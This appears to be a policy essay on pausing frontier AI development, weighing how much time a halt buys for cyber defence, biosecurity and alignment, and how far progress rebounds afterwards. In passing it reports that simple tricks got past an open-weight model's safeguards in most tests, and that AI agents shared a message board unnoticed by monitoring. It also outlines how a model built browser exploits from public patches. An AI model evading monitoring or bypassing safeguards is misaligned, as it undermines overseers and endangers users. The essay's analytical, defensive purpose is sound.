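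Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing. A data centre could serve permitted models while training a forbidden one on some of its chips. Large pre-training runs keep thousands of chips working in step for weeks, which leaves a recognisable pattern in network traffic and power use. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because the model spends much of the run producing answers, as it does for customers. That is a serious gap if, as Hammond argues, the newest capabilities come mostly from post-training.

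The limits would have to tighten over time as well. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, a given capability would need only a thirty-sixth of the compute after two years. A result that took 10²⁶ operations when the agreement began would then take fewer than 3 × 10²⁴, about half of what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Restricting research would slow these improvements, but it would mean supervising people as well as machines.

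An agreement would also need a rule against publishing weights above the permitted level. If inspectors found a secret model in time, the government could seize the computers and delete the weights, so the developer would gain little. But if the weights were published, every later cheater could start from a more capable model. The other parties could respond only by cutting the compute that anyone may hold, and they would have to do so before somebody used the published model to build a stronger one.

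## What the time gained would be worth

A few months is plenty of time for some defensive work, contrary to the complaint that a halt buys "only the lag". Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Claude Mythos Preview, about as many as it had fixed in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Other defences take years, however good the models are.

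The number of months gained also depends on which danger is the concern. In the running example, with a four-month lag and six months to the danger level, a halt by all American developers would delay the first dangerous system by roughly seven to 17 months. All of that delay counts if the concern is losing control of the system. If the concern is criminals using a downloaded model, only the delay beyond the four-month lag counts, which is three to 13 months, or nothing if followers keep their old speed.

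### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner proposed treating the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer, in which people can build defences against that capability.

Toner argues that although the best model of the day costs more to build each year, the cost of reproducing any given ability falls fast. An ability that once took a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that wanted to permanently keep one fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from criminals would have to watch more and more people and machines, with less and less success. Toner would rather delay the spread a little and use the delay well. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had similarly argued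 a year earlier, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), that controlling what developers build becomes less feasible as their number grows.

The two ways to lengthen the buffer are to delay an ability's wide availability and to recognise sooner that the ability is coming, for example by testing how much a model helps people with no training in biology. OpenAI had already written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, so Toner thought that buffer had already begun.

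A halt delays wide availability of a dangerous model, but defenders lose the chance to study it first. Without a halt, defenders in the running example have four months to study and use the model before an open-weight model matches it in month 10. With a halt, if open-weight developers move at half speed once they lead, the first dangerous model appears in month 16. If its developer publishes the weights immediately, everybody gets it on the same day. Defenders have six more months to prepare, but for something nobody has yet demonstrated. That suits defences such as stockpiling masks, which depend more on time and money than on a better model.

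### Repairing software

The world had an adaptation buffer in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and at first gave it only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could also build complete attacks by itself. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

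Epoch AI's Firefox test showed what an unsophisticated attacker could do with GLM-5.3. The test targeted the patch gap, the time between a developer publishing a security fix in a program's code and the fix reaching users. Anyone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong with the old version, which most people are still running. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how GLM-5.3 did this for all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. It built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

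The model needed more than the published fix to reach the file. In one attempt, it used a memory bug to read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections kept it from the file. It had to diagnose crashes, drop approaches that failed and add further stages to the attack. Its attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks of this kind should be harder.

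Each attack took at most 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing. Epoch AI had first spent more than $100,000 on experiments and building a realistic test environment, and a real attacker would have to pay some of that too. Similar attempts on Google Chrome cost roughly another $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

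Less than five months earlier, only frontier models were known to have this ability. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported in June that Mythos had built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox patches. It also built eight exploits for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, each in 5.7 hours or less. Anthropic pointed out that the source code of those Windows patches isn't public, and that a shortage of reverse-engineering expertise used to hold attackers back.

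Defenders are much slower than this. The ratings company Moody's found that known exploited flaws take a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Companies often test a patch before installing it, in case it crashes something, and many patches require downtime. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but even a week is longer than GLM-5.3 needed. Repairing more flaws also gives attackers more published fixes to read. A few extra months would therefore help most if software makers and their customers used them to change how they release and install updates, because every later fix would then arrive sooner.

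The backlog of known flaws is a separate problem. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of these to the projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers, and the maintainers had fixed 629 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) put the figures for 22 May at 1,596 reported and 97 fixed. Between those dates, the share fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unfixed reports tripled to about 4,460. Maintainers fixed just under 100 flaws a month. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

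VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts even fewer repairs: 217, with 15 added since September. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), 217 is the number that Anthropic's public ledger marks as "fixed", while 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer has published a repair. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has some interest in a harsh verdict.

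The situation is probably better than either count suggests. Anthropic added nearly two thirds of the ledger's entries after early September, so many maintainers had only weeks to respond. The count also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. Some of the reports are wrong. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, examined 34 of them and found that 19 described no vulnerability (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

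People who can check a report and write a fix are scarce. Anthropic has said that it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". KIberblick runs a much smaller search and checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed the problems described in about 80% of its 120 reports. Anthropic would gain more from extra reviewers than from a model that found another 40,000 candidates.

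Unfixed flaws are also becoming more dangerous. From January 2027 Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same one. Anthropic acknowledges in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some repairs can't be done that fast, such as those to critical infrastructure or those that require a change to a technical standard. For those repairs, three to 13 extra months would be worth a great deal. But attackers already have GLM-5.3, so a halt now could delay only the next advance in hacking.

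### Preparing for biological attacks

Biological defence is the clearest case in which a few months would be too short. In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, Amodei worries that capable models may let somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, and calls defending against one "a multi-year operational task in the best case". Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines, as a precedent. The first of those vaccines were in use within a year of the virus being identified, so most of the time is needed for manufacturing and for reaching billions of people, which a better model would not speed up very much.

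Some parts of the defence are quicker to put in place than others. Toner, who claims no expertise in biosecurity, suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. A government could plausibly pass a screening rule and stockpile some equipment within a year, but researchers have been trying to make a universal flu vaccine for decades.

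This work can start before any halt. Six extra months may let a government that is already partway through a two-year programme finish it before the danger arrives, while a government that has done nothing will only have time to begin one. Only an agreement that also bound followers and lasted for years would provide the kind of time that Amodei describes.

### Alignment research

Nobody can say how many months alignment research needs, because there is no set list of remaining work to count. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years. A halt that protects for seven to 17 months would at best come close to Amodei's figure and would fall far short of Lifland's.

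Some of the work is ordinary engineering that could be done in months. A company that stopped to build better monitoring could probably close gaps like the one that let OpenAI's agents share a message board unnoticed. Securing the laboratories against spies is also partly engineering. Parrack thinks pacing would give American companies time to do it, though they would probably need government help to defend against a state. Companies can fix their own systems quickly. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026), though we can't tell from this how many remain.

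The harder question is whether methods that work on today's models will still work on much more capable ones. Researchers can't test that during a halt, because those models don't exist. A partial answer to this question may be worth very little, whereas partly finished software repairs still stop some attacks. For a related reason, Toner doesn't extend the adaptation buffer to AI takeover. People have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

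Delay may at least set the companies back less than it seems. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A company that avoided such setbacks by going more slowly would get some of the time back.

### The defenders' shrinking advantage

A halt would erode defenders' lead over attackers, which ordinary pacing need not do. While the frontier keeps moving, a defender with access to the best closed models stays months ahead of an attacker who uses downloaded ones. During a halt, the attacker's models keep improving while the defender's stay the same. If open-weight developers start four months behind and keep their previous pace, the defender's lead falls to two months after two months and disappears after four. If they then pass the halted frontier and publish their models, attackers will have models that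 defenders did not get to use first.

A halt could weaken defences if the main defence against a dangerous AI is a better AI, because it would stop frontier developers from building the better AI while open-weight developers carry on. Toner has heard people argue that defenders could always use a GPT-6 to stop attacks planned with a GPT-5, and thinks this can work to some extent in some cases.

Defenders are a long way from making full use of the models they already have. Outside security firms had reviewed only about a sixth of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate flaws by November. Defenders can also get better at using a model without the model itself changing. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits its progress both to more capable models and to much better techniques for steering them, running them at scale and filtering out false alarms. These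 techniques could still improve during a halt, even though the models would not.

Rediscovery helps defenders if they move fast enough. If models of similar strength tend to find the same flaws, a defender who searches a program with the frozen model and repairs everything it finds will leave much less for a follower's model to discover when it reaches the same level. The ledger provides some support for this. Duplicates in it rose from two to 1,670 between September and November, and VulnCheck takes this to mean that other people were finding the same flaws first. Some of the duplicates may instead be Anthropic's own models reporting one flaw twice.

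The frontier companies could also use the chips freed by the halt to search more code, check more reports and draft more repairs. Parrack estimates that the American advantage in compute is enough to put "several AI defenders against every AI attacker" that China fields. The argument is more convincing for checking code than for protecting a hospital's network, where somebody still has to schedule the downtime for repairs. The defenders also have to cover every way in, since an attacker needs only one.

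Running many copies of a halted frontier model helps defenders less once open-weight models surpass it, because a thousand copies may all miss a flaw that a stronger model would find. Defenders could download the stronger model too, but they would start on the same day as the attackers, who need two days to build an exploit, while a typical repair takes three months.

So a halt would give defenders more time but take away their head start with a better model. In the running example, with followers at half speed in the lead phase, defenders would give up four months of sole access to a dangerous model and get six more months to prepare. That would be a poor trade if finding flaws were the difficult part. The experience of 2026 suggests that repairing flaws and installing the fixes are harder, which makes the trade better, provided that people spend the extra months on repairs.

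### The rebound after a halt

Another objection is that compute overhang, the burst of progress from chips and ideas stored up during a halt, would cancel much of the delay.

Suppose the halt lasts *H* months and begins when the companies are *m* months from the danger level. If they work *r* times as fast after the restart as they would have without the halt, they reach that level *m*/*r* months after restarting, for a net delay of *H* − *m*(1 − 1/*r*) months.

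| Length of halt | Time left to danger level | Speed after restart | Delay that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | normal | 4 months |
| 4 months | 6 months | double | 1 month |
| 4 months | 6 months | triple | none |
| 4 months | 24 months | 1.2 times normal | none |
| 24 months | 6 months | triple | 20 months |

Companies can easily make up the time lost to a short halt, especially an early one, because they then have a long time to catch up. They can't fully make up for a halt that is longer than the time they had left before reaching the danger level. If they were six months from that level when a 24-month halt began, the halt would gain 18 months even if they reached the level on the day they restarted.

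How fast the companies restart depends on what work continued during the halt. If research carried on and only the last large training run was missing, much as in Anthropic's six-week delay, they could recover almost everything. They would recover less if the halt also capped the compute for research, or if falling revenue made them cancel orders for chips. Their researchers would also have spent the halt with frozen models as assistants and without experiments at the largest scale, so they would still lack some ideas.

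The rebound matters only if the halted companies restart early enough to reach the danger level before a follower does. In the example with followers at half speed in the lead phase, a follower gets there in month 16. Companies that restarted in month 10 would arrive at the same time if they worked at normal speed. At double speed they would arrive in month 13, and the protection would fall from ten months to seven. If they restarted after month 13, they would not get there first even at double speed.

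A burst of progress after the halt doesn't undo work finished during it. Repaired programs stay repaired, and the stockpiled masks are still in the warehouse. The burst does more harm to work that has to keep pace with the models. If companies cover six months of progress in two, safety researchers have a third of the usual time to examine each new model before the next one arrives. Several new dangers may also arrive together, which is the situation in which Toner is least optimistic about our chances. A staged restart would spread the progress over more time. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement would partly do this, but companies would find it hardest to accept when a follower had already reached the level at which they stopped.
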